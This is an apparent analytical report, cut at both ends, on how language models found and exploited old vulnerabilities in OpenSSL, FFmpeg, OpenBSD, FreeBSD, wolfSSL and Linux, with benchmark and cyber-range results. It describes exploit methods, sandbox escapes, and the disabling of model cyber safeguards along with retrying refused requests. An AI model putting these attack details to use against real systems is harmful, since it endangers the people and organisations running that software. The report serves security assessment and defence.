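An attacker would therefore have to send a certificate of more than a gigabyte (a normal one is a few kilobytes) to a 32-bit program that prints or logs the certificates it receives. The program would then try to write billions of characters into a tiny block of memory and would most likely crash. The flaw affects versions from 3.0 onwards, so it was at most about five years old.

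Leano mentions neither the rating nor any of these conditions. Other organisations disagreed widely about the flaw's severity. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-31789* shows that GitHub's database lists it as critical, SUSE rates it high, Red Hat rates it low, and Debian rates it "unimportant". OpenSSL's rating is the best supported, because its advisory explains what an attack would require.

Leano also reports that a single scan of more than 600,000 lines of OpenSSL code took less than six hours and produced 411 possible vulnerabilities. Xint's staff tried to reproduce the 17 that the tool rated most severe. They reproduced 14 in under an hour and judged the other three false positives. They sent OpenSSL only CVE-2026-31789, so its busy maintainers could concentrate on "an impactful threat".

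Xint was considerate to report only one of its 14 reproduced "crits" to the maintainers, but that choice makes the other 13 look doubtful. If Xint picked the most important one and OpenSSL gave it the lowest possible rating, the tool probably overrated the rest as well. But without reports on the others, outsiders cannot tell whether they were serious, or even whether they were vulnerabilities.

Xint found a more realistic OpenSSL flaw in August. If a multi-threaded program first checks certificates from a trusted authority on several connections at once, one thread can release data that another is still reading. With the right timing, a stranger on the network could crash the program this way without a giant certificate. The flaw affects only version 4.0, and someone else reported it publicly four days after Xint did.

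## Why had fuzzers and human reviewers missed these flaws?

Developers had fuzzed and reviewed Firefox, OpenSSL and FFmpeg for many years before language models found old flaws in them. The usual fuzzers had never run the code behind Big Sleep's SQLite bug, and they seldom hit the right timing for races like the one in ksmbd. Other flaws needed a rare value to trigger them or caused no crash, and some may have survived because nobody had read the code closely.

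### Code that no harness reached

Google's OSS-Fuzz service covers more than 1,300 open-source projects, but it barely tests some. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how one of the company's researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the GNOME desktop's media library, in December 2024. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two harnesses, which reached about 19% of the code. OpenSSL, by comparison, has 139 harnesses. The researcher used a conventional method, a custom generator that produced MP4 files for the fuzzer.

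Even a well-covered program may depend on a library that nobody fuzzes. The document viewer Evince opens PDF files with Poppler, which had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But Evince also comes with DjVuLibre, which reads a late-1990s format for scanned documents, and the OSS-Fuzz build left it out. The researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and a colleague then showed that an attacker could take over a computer if the victim opened a malicious file.

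In 2023 Google began using language models to write the missing harnesses. The model drafts a harness, tries to compile it and uses any error messages to correct the draft. It then runs the harness briefly, fixes obvious mistakes, runs it for longer and works out what caused any crashes. Google also gives the model the project's function definitions and existing tests to reduce guesswork.

Google (2024) reported that by November 2024 these harnesses had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. According to SC Media, most were reads outside the bounds of a block of memory, and all 26 were found using Google's code-bison, a much weaker model than those used for the 2026 discoveries. The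 model did not have to analyze the bugs, because the fuzzer found them once it could reach the code.

The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL. Google believes the flaw had been there for about two decades and that existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The flaw affects programs that define their own elliptic curve, a mathematical structure used in encryption, by passing OpenSSL a polynomial. If the polynomial is invalid in a particular way, OpenSSL can read or write outside an array.

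OpenSSL (2024) rated the flaw low severity and did not issue a special release, because the protocols its developers knew of either allow only a fixed list of curves or use an encoding that cannot express the bad polynomial. The Hacker News (2024) gives a CVSS score of 4.3, or medium. The harness reached the bug easily because it called a low-level function directly. The flaw mattered little in practice because real programs would almost never pass that function the values the harness used.

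Another of the 26 was in cJSON, a small library for reading JSON. A person had already written a harness for the faulty function, but the model's harness found a new vulnerability in it. Coverage records whether a fuzzer ran a line of code, but the line may fail only with certain settings or values.

### A video frame with 65,536 slices

GitHub gives an invented example in which a fuzzer runs a web server function 1,910 times without crashing it. The function divides by zero when one number in the request is exactly 4,312, and none of the inputs contained that number. A vulnerability that Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats, also depends on a rare value.

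H.264 divides each frame of a video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. To smooth the edge between two blocks, the decoder sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice owns each block. Simplified, the logic is:

```c
uint16_t owner[N];                    /* 16 bits: values 0 to 65,535 */
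int      slice;                       /* 32 bits: no practical limit */

memset(owner, -1, sizeof owner);      /* every entry is now 65,535, "no owner" */
/* ... */
if (owner[neighbour] == slice)        /* also true if slice is 65,535 */
    use_pixels(neighbour);            /* but there is no such block */
```

Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so the counter never gets near 65,535. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice is number 65,535, which FFmpeg also uses to mean "no owner". The decoder then treats the empty space beyond the edge of the frame as a real neighbour and writes outside its memory.

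As with the SQLite bug, coverage doesn't help a fuzzer, because slice 65,535 runs the same lines of code as slice 5. The input also has to be unusually large. In a well-formed video, every slice contains at least one block, so the frame would need at least 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. GitHub notes that most fuzzers limit input size and typically allow only 1 to 10 milliseconds per input. That is probably too short to decode such a frame. GitHub cites a flaw in the library libxml2 that requires more than two gigabytes of input, and one in Poppler that takes 12 hours to trigger.

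To find the flaw, a human reviewer would have had to connect the size of the table's entries, the value that marks an empty one and the missing limit on the counter. Each looks reasonable alone, and C programmers often fill a table with −1. Carlini and colleagues trace the choice of −1 to the 2003 code that introduced H.264 support. That choice became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a developer reorganised the code, so they call the flaw 16 years old.

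They do not consider it critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but they think turning that into a working attack would be difficult. It would probably just crash a video program. Claude itself sometimes rated bugs more severely. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE* (2026) records that the model gave a high rating to another FFmpeg bug, which makes the decoder for GoToMeeting recordings read four bytes past the end of a block of memory.

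Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg, which also turned up other flaws in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 decoders.

### OpenBSD's impossible condition

The oldest publicised bug that Mythos Preview found was 27 years old. The bug was in the TCP code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. TCP is the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

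TCP numbers the bytes that one computer sends to another, and the receiver confirms which ones have arrived. A 1996 extension called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets the receiver confirm a range of bytes even if earlier ones are missing. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges that the receiver has not yet confirmed. When a confirmation fills a hole, OpenBSD removes that hole from the list. When a confirmation reveals a later gap, OpenBSD attaches a new hole to the last one on the list.

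OpenBSD checked that the end of each confirmed range was plausible but did not check the start. This was usually harmless, because confirming bytes that had already arrived changes nothing.

The other mistake was to assume that a last hole would always exist to attach the new one to. If a single confirmation removed the only hole and also required a new one, OpenBSD would follow a null pointer and crash. For that to happen, the confirmed range would have to start both at or before the beginning of the hole, to fill it, and after the highest byte confirmed so far, to reveal a new gap. The highest confirmed byte comes after the hole, so no starting number should meet both conditions.

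But TCP's numbers restart from zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which amounts to measuring the shorter way around the clock. Suppose the hole begins at twelve o'clock and the highest confirmed byte is at two. Seven o'clock is five hours before twelve and five hours after two, so it passes both tests.

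The sequence numbers in a genuine TCP connection are always close together, so the comparison works correctly for them. But OpenBSD never checked the start of the acknowledged range, so someone on the other end of the connection could send a number about half the sequence space away, where the comparison gives the wrong answer.

OpenBSD (2026) fixed both mistakes on 25 March:

```c
if (SEQ_LT(sack.start, tp->snd_una))     /* new: reject an implausible start */
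    continue;
/* ... */
if (p != NULL &&                         /* new: is there a last hole? */
    SEQ_LT(tp->rcv_lastsack, sack.start)) {
```

A comment below the second check described the pointer to the last hole as "not NULL", meaning not empty. This was true for every genuine connection, so a reviewer had little reason to doubt it.

Whether fuzzing could have found the bug is less clear than in FFmpeg's case. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, points out that a test would have to produce a range starting more than two billion bytes away from the real gap. Many starting numbers would work, up to roughly one for each byte of unconfirmed data on the connection. With 64 kilobytes of such data, a random starting number would work about once in 65,000 tries at best. A fuzzer that could hold a TCP connection open with exactly one hole might therefore have found the bug fairly quickly. Building a harness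 that does this is difficult, and neither Plura nor Carlini and colleagues report trying one.

The bug lets a remote attacker repeatedly crash any OpenBSD computer that answers TCP connections, but it gives the attacker no control over the machine and reveals no data. Under CVSS 3.1, a remote crash that requires no account scores 7.5, which is rated high. OpenBSD labelled the patch a "reliability fix", not a "security fix", and Plura thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice.

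The developers could have chosen this label even if they thought an attacker could cause the crash. OpenBSD also used it that spring for a flaw that let a malicious server crash a program by making it follow a null pointer. The developers seem to keep "security fix" mostly for more dangerous problems.

Carlini and colleagues describe this as the most critical vulnerability they found in OpenBSD after a thousand runs. Those runs cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this vulnerability cost less than $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would find it.

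### Flaws that cause no crash

The FFmpeg and OpenBSD bugs cause crashes, which a fuzzer can detect, but a logic error may leave a program running normally while it does something its security rules forbid. A function in the cryptography library Botan was supposed to report whether the user had chosen to trust a certificate. According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the function compared only the owner's name and a key identifier with those of the trusted certificates. Anyone who creates a certificate can choose both, so a forged certificate could pass.

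The flaw in wolfSSL, another cryptography library, was similar. A digital signature covers a short summary of a message, called a hash. WolfSSL did not check that the hashing method was suitable for the type of key, so it could accept a signature it should have rejected. Both libraries' flaws received CVEs in 2026 and have since been fixed. The OpenSSL command that ignored everything after the first 16 megabytes of a signed file had the same sort of flaw.

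A fuzzer could run any of this code millions of times without detecting anything wrong, because accepting a certificate is normal behavior for the program. A tester could add an assertion that stops the program whenever it trusts a certificate not on the list, but anyone who thought to add it would probably have found the mistake already. A language model can infer what the code is supposed to do from its names and comments, and compare that with what the code does.

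The lack of a crash also makes the model's reports harder to check. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have a nearly perfect automatic test for memory errors but not for logic errors. Vidoc Security tried to reproduce the wolfSSL flaw with publicly available models, and the closest report identified a missing check in the right place but described it as a check on the length of the hash. A developer who followed that report could have added a length check and left the real flaw in place.

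### Does an old bug have to be a deep one?

Carlini and colleagues argue that people audit this software so often that they have already fixed nearly all its trivial bugs, so the rest are "almost by definition" hard to find. One of their examples is strong evidence against this.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the part of the FreeBSD operating system that authenticates users of its NFS file server. The code reserves 128 bytes, fills the first 32 and copies data from the client's request into the remaining 96. The only limit on that data is 400 bytes, so the copy can write up to 304 bytes past the end of the reserved space. Introductory security courses teach this kind of buffer overflow, and Carlini and colleagues call it "relatively straightforward".

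They suggest that people skip such code because they assume someone has already checked it. Fuzzers that send random requests would practically never reach the faulty copy, because the server immediately rejects any request without a 16-byte value that matches a known client.

A bug's age shows how long it could have been found, but not whether anyone had looked for it. The flaw in DjVuLibre could survive because its file format had fallen out of common use. Exiv2, a library that handles photo metadata, had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years when researchers reported further vulnerabilities. GitHub's explanation is that people tend to test the code that reads media files more than the code that writes them.

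A search that should have found a bug but didn't is better evidence that the bug was hard to find. Such tests are rare, and fuzzers often do well in them. In DARPA's contest, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws when the organisers' harnesses led to them. No one has published such a test for the H.264 bug, but FFmpeg's popular decoders had been fuzzed heavily, and there is a good explanation for why the fuzzing missed it. The FreeBSD bug most likely went unnoticed because few people had ever looked.

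### What small models recognised

A flaw that any competent reader would spot can still go unnoticed if nobody looks at the right function. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test that Fort ran for AISLE after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. To see how much of the work of finding the bugs lay in recognising them, he gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD, with some explanation of what the code was for.

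All eight models identified the FreeBSD overflow, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD bug, although the models were prompted to consider what happens when the sequence numbers wrap around. Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity but called the OpenBSD code secure.

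Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, and that inexpensive models searching everywhere could find more bugs than one highly capable model searching only where bugs seem likely. He acknowledged that he had not tested whether small models could find the flaws in a whole codebase.

A follow-up test made the FreeBSD result look weaker. A reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after he gave it the corrected code. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the bug in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. In the first test, most of the models had correctly worked out that the buffer had 96 bytes left, so they had not simply guessed. But a report of a vulnerability is much weaker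 evidence when it comes from a model that usually reports one in safe code too.

False alarms like these are the main obstacle to Fort's plan of searching everywhere. If a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of sound functions, a scan of 10,000 of them would produce more than 6,000 false reports. The rate in a real scan could be much lower, because a recently corrected function still looks a lot like a faulty one. Fort agrees that a system has to filter out false reports before anyone sends them to maintainers.

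Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objects that recognising a flaw in a selected function is far easier than finding it. The company gave five models the entire file containing each of two vulnerabilities, with no hints, and ran each model eight times. It reports that none found either vulnerability correctly. The models did much better when given only the faulty function.

Vidoc Security tried something in between. It also started from the right file, but had the model divide the file into pieces and then examine each piece separately. The FreeBSD file, for example, became 42 pieces. Both companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so their results can go side by side:

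| Code given to the model | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Faulty function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File divided by the model (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Semgrep's figures for FreeBSD count runs whose main finding was the right function and which explained at least part of how the bug works. Its figures for OpenBSD count only runs with a complete explanation. Vidoc Security counted runs that identified the same underlying cause, which may be a looser standard.

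The companies' results suggest that a model reading a whole file at once has trouble selecting the right function, but that examining every function in turn easily avoids this problem. Vidoc Security did this for less than $30 per file. It does not say how many false reports the other parts of the file produced, though, and it still had to know which file to examine, whereas Anthropic's search went through hundreds of files in FreeBSD's kernel.

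Both public models failed to reproduce FFmpeg's H.264 bug, even with Vidoc Security's method. This is further evidence that the bug was harder to see than the FreeBSD flaw. Almost any model could recognise the FreeBSD flaw, and a human reviewer would probably have caught it by carefully reading the function containing it.

All three companies sell AI tools or services for finding vulnerabilities, and each one's conclusion favours its own approach. Their results are still fairly consistent. A strong model matters for subtle flaws like OpenBSD's, while for simpler ones the main difficulty is covering all the code and discarding false alarms.

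### When separate finders report the same flaw

If a flaw was easy for current models to find, other people using them should find it too. Maintainers began to see this in 2026. The kernel developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said that Linux's security team was seeing two people report the same bug every day, which had never happened before. He said reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that most of the recent ones were correct.

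In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimated in May that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file server, had been reported more than once. The invalid reports seemed to be "all invalid in their own ways", so a second report of the same problem is a good sign that it is real. More than a third of the flaws in OpenSSL's advisories from April to August also had several finders.

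These figures probably understate how many people could have found each flaw, because once maintainers fix a bug, nobody else can report it. But the finders were not fully independent, since two people who give the same model the same file and a similar request are repeating one search. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the "enormous duplication" on different people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

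The duplicate reports suggest that the models available in 2026 could easily find many of these flaws. They don't show that the flaws were easy to find for earlier tools or for people, who had missed some of them for more than a decade. They also provide no evidence about flaws that only one person has reported, which may be harder to find.

Duplication also shortens the time a flaw stays unknown. Tom's Hardware reports that Torvalds argued bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". Under the kernel's current documentation, people should send them straight to the relevant maintainers instead of the private security list. Anyone who keeps such a flaw private for 90 days has to assume that someone else, possibly an attacker, will find it in the meantime.

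### Were any of the flaws new in kind?

Nearly all the flaws in the public record are of familiar types. The FreeBSD bug is a missing length check, and Botan's is an incomplete comparison. OpenBSD's requires an unusual combination of mistakes, but programmers have known about integer overflows and null pointers for decades. Mozilla had more Mythos Preview findings to examine than almost anyone, and Epoch AI notes that Mozilla saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

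The strongest candidate for a different kind of finding came on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) says the weaknesses are in the complex mathematical problems behind online encryption.

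The flaws in Botan and wolfSSL were programming mistakes, whereas a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects even a perfect implementation. Fuzzers and code reviewers could not have found such a weakness, because the software does exactly what its designers specified. To fix it, developers have to replace the algorithm wherever people use it, not just correct a few lines of code.

Even so, this category is not new, since cryptographers have broken widely used algorithms before and the CVE Program already allows for algorithms that become insecure. The mathematical method of attack may be new, but the companies are withholding it.

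The two companies say the weaknesses have always existed. Long survival is better evidence that a flaw was hard to find here than it was in FreeBSD's case, because cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many people have tried to break it. But the companies have not named the algorithms, so the public cannot tell how much scrutiny they had received. The companies' statement also omits how much of the work the models did and whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

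Their severity is equally hard to judge from outside. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. But they reported the weaknesses to the government and now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

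## Can the flaws be turned into working attacks?

Severity ratings are usually based on an estimate of what an attacker could do. Mozilla generally assumes that a memory error in Firefox is exploitable and doesn't build an exploit to check, and nobody has published a working attack on the ksmbd flaw that o3 found. Researchers have also tested whether language models can write exploits. A working exploit is much better evidence than an estimate, but how much it proves depends on which defences the testers left on and how much help the model had.

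### 181 Firefox exploits from a few bugs

In a test published in March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in Firefox and asked it for an attack that would read and write a file on the target computer. A web page's code must never be able to do this. They ran the test several hundred times, spent about $4,000 and got two working exploits. They concluded that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

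In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded 181 times on the same test and gained partial control another 29 times. Anthropic's system card for the model, a document on its abilities and risks, describes the test as 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. The 181 successes appear to come from those 250 trials, which would make the success rate 72%.

Almost every successful run used the same two bugs. Each trial named one group of crashes as a starting point, but the model could look at all the crashes and choose the most promising. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs. Across its testing, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

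The figure of 181 therefore measures how consistently the model could exploit a good bug once it had one. It does not mean that 181 flaws were exploitable, or that most of the 50 groups contained an exploitable flaw. Mozilla had rated 14 flaws from the original search as high severity. Some of those may lie outside the JavaScript engine, the only part of Firefox in this test, so the 14 cannot be compared directly with the four.

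The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a success was only the first part of an attack on a real user. The bugs were also already fixed in Firefox 148.

Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview went further with other browser flaws. In one case it combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. In another, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to build a web page that let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel when someone visited the page. These would be among the most severe results in the record, but Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched.

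### What a typical crash leads to

Carlini and colleagues also ran a test in which models had to find the flaws themselves. They took about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with roughly 7,000 entry points, and ran each model once on each entry point. They then graded the worst crash it produced on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full attacker control over which instructions the program runs next.

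| Step | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| 5 (full control) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced no crash on about nine in ten entry points. More than 95% of the crashes it did produce were minor, on the two lowest steps of the severity scale. About one crash in 60 gave full control, which is about one for every 700 entry points. The maintainers of curl and OpenSSL likewise gave low ratings to most of the reports they received.

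The ten cases of full control are still important because they came from a single pass over fully patched projects that Google's fuzzers test continuously, and one such flaw in a popular library can matter more than hundreds of minor crashes. The newer model's advantage over its predecessors was also greatest for the most severe results. It produced a little more than twice as many mild crashes as they did, and it achieved full control, which they had never done.

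The scale measures how far the model got in one run, so with more work it might have taken some of the 595 mild crashes further. The scale may also overstate the danger in some cases, because full control of a program through a test entry point is a threat only if a real program passes an attacker's data to the same code. This condition also limited the danger of the elliptic-curve flaw that Google's fuzzing harness exposed in OpenSSL.

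### Root access to a FreeBSD server

The best-documented exploit is for CVE-2026-4747, the 17-year-old buffer overflow in FreeBSD's NFS file server. Carlini and colleagues used the setup from their OpenBSD search but also asked Mythos Preview to write exploits, so that they could report the most severe bugs first. After several hours and hundreds of files, it produced a working attack that gives a stranger on the network root access (complete control of the machine).

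According to Carlini and colleagues, no person helped after the first request. An independent security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance. This is one of the few cases in which someone outside Anthropic also showed that an attack works.

Gaps in FreeBSD's defences made the exploit easier. Compilers can place a guard value after a buffer so that a program detects an overflow before it does harm. FreeBSD's compiler settings added the guard only to functions containing arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers. FreeBSD also does not randomise where the kernel sits in memory, so the attacker did not need a second flaw to find it. The model still had to get past the check that rejects requests from unknown clients, and it found that a server offering NFS version 4 discloses most of the information needed to do so.

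Carlini and colleagues say they might have assumed from the source code alone that the guard value made the flaw unexploitable. Trying the attack showed that this bug was more severe than it might have seemed.

Carlini and colleagues give no CVSS score for the flaw, but one that lets an attacker without an account take complete control of a machine over the network normally scores 9.8, or critical. Only machines that run the NFS server are at risk, and many organisations keep such servers off the public internet. Carlini and colleagues report no attacks that used the flaw.

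This was also the easiest to recognise of the three old bugs Anthropic publicised in April. The other two, in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, were less dangerous.

### Forged certificates and wolfSSL

An exploit for a logic flaw does not have to defeat memory randomisation or guard values. Mythos Preview built one for CVE-2026-5194, the wolfSSL flaw that let the library accept signatures it should have rejected. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said an attacker could use the exploit to forge certificates and set up a genuine-looking fake website for a bank or email provider.

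The fake site would fool only software that uses wolfSSL to check certificates, and the main web browsers use other libraries. A more likely target is a connected device that uses wolfSSL when it downloads updates or sends data. Anthropic says that billions of devices use the library, but it doesn't say how many accept certificates in the way the flaw requires.

Anthropic credits both the discovery and the exploit to the model and does not say how much its staff contributed. Its update gives no severity score and mentions no attacks. The wolfSSL developers have fixed the flaw, but devices that rarely receive patches may remain vulnerable for years.

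### Gaining root on Linux

Mythos Preview found many memory errors in the Linux kernel, and an attacker could trigger many of them over a network. But even after several thousand scans, it could not turn any of those into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

Mythos Preview did better when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine. A single flaw usually allows only one forbidden action, such as either reading or overwriting a piece of kernel memory. Mythos Preview therefore used one flaw to learn the kernel's layout and others to change the data that determines who is an administrator. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen working exploits that combined two, three or four flaws in this way.

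A flaw that lets an ordinary local user become root usually scores around 7.8, which is rated high. On shared servers it can matter more than the score suggests, because an attacker who has broken into one minor account can use it to take over the machine. Carlini and colleagues say that the model found and combined the flaws on its own. Outsiders could check little of this, because most of the flaws were unpatched or only just patched in April, and Carlini and colleagues pointed to only one public fix and published hashes for some of the rest. They mention no attacks that used the flaws.

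They gave the model 100 known Linux memory-corruption flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick the ones it might be able to exploit. It chose 40, and more than half of its attempts to gain root access with them succeeded. The harder of the two exploits they explain took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

Both exploits require a network-administration permission that most hardened machines do not give ordinary users. The model may also have memorized something about such old flaws. In a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting them, although Carlini and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the results overall.

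One of these flaws also shows how a crash report can understate a bug's severity. The fuzzer syzkaller found the flaw in 2024 and classified it as a read outside a block of memory, because the kernel's sanitizer reports the first illegal access. The same faulty index then led to a write, which was not in the report. Mythos Preview used that write to gain root access.

### Flaws that the models could not exploit

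In April, Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write in a virtual-machine monitor, the software that keeps one customer's virtual machine separate from another's on a shared server. The flaw let a malicious virtual machine corrupt the memory of the program running it. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be easy to use the flaw to crash the host's software, but the model could not build an attack that took control of the host. Such an attack could have exposed other customers' data, which would be much more severe than a crash.

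According to Anthropic's system card, outside testers reported that an early version of the model also failed to find a new way out of a sandbox that was up to date and properly configured. It could escape from other sandboxes by using known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes.

Failures like these do not prove that a flaw is harmless. The testers limited how much text the model could process. That limit was still restricting its performance, and they expected it to do better with a higher one. Carlini and colleagues also warn against relying on defences that only make an attack tedious, since a model can easily repeat tedious steps. They expect defences that block an attack outright, including memory randomisation, to hold up better.

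### How often known flaws are exploitable

In later tests, researchers gave models known flaws, which makes the results easier to compare. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's researchers, describes two academic tests. ExploitBench covers attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, and ExploitGym also includes Linux and projects from OSS-Fuzz. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models recent security patches and asked them to attack the unpatched versions.

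| Test | What the model received | Defences | Flaws exploited by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Vulnerable V8 build and the patch | V8's internal sandbox on | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Optional defences off | 157 of 898 |
| Firefox patches | Patch and builds from before and after it | JavaScript engine only, no browser | 8 of 18 |
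| Windows kernel patches | Compiled code from before and after the patch, and Microsoft's advisory | Running copy of Windows Server | 8 of 21 |

The success rates range from 17% to 51%, far above the one crash in 60 that led to full control in the OSS-Fuzz test. The main reason is probably that developers had already confirmed these flaws as vulnerabilities, often in software where a memory error is especially useful to an attacker. The ExploitBench flaws came from a list of V8 exploits, so people had probably already shown that many of them were exploitable. The models also had information about where to look.

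The results somewhat support Mozilla's habit of treating a memory error in a browser as exploitable until shown otherwise, but they give much less reason to assume the same about an ordinary crash in a library.

Other models did much worse in these tests. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. On the Firefox patches, the newer Opus 4.8 completed two exploits, and on Windows only Mythos Preview completed any. Most models could reach the flaws and cause crashes, but few could then take control of the software. On Windows, Opus 4.8 caused crashes with 15 of the 21 flaws but completed no exploits.

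Anthropic ran the Claude models in the academic tests, but ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts. Mythos Preview exploited an old V8 flaw in a way that Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had discussed with another expert and that both had dismissed as too complex. Even so, the highest level in ExploitBench amounts to control of one browser tab, which an attacker would still need to escape.

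Xiao and colleagues also compared their results with Microsoft's predictions, which rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control with at least one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Triggering a flaw falls well short of exploiting it, so triggering 13 does not show that Microsoft was wrong about all of them. The full exploit is better evidence that such predictions, which assume human attackers, may be too low.

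A fix makes a flaw easier to attack on any computer that has not yet received it. In the Firefox test, the first exploit took just under an hour, while the patches Xiao and colleagues studied typically spent 19 days in Mozilla's public source code before reaching users. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Turning an exploit into a real campaign takes further work, such as finding victims and avoiding detection.

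#### Scores from the second half of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better, scoring 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. But it scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The model is also less likely to have seen them in its training data, which would make 39% the better guide to how it handles a newly discovered flaw.

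Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware and use them to reach a set goal:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Neither model could solve the elite challenges.

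Anthropic's models also improved. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it scored well above Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and both the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests. Higher scores on these tests mean that fewer flaws can be safely dismissed as too difficult to exploit, not that the flaws themselves became more severe.

### A hardened network with no defenders

An attacker usually has to break into several machines in turn to take over a company's network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The government institute then built harder simulations, called cyber ranges.

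On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April network. Its designers did not plant a way in, and the models found routes the institute had not intended to leave open.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

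Thesis9 also reports that the attack was easier because no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder during those five hours, though many smaller organisations have nobody watching either.

The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version would therefore refuse much of this work, although an attacker can retry requests that it refuses.

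The range tests a whole intrusion, which can exploit poor settings or stolen passwords as well as software flaws. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how severe any particular vulnerability is, but they do show that models can carry an attack through many steps without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

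### The PHP flaws that attackers used

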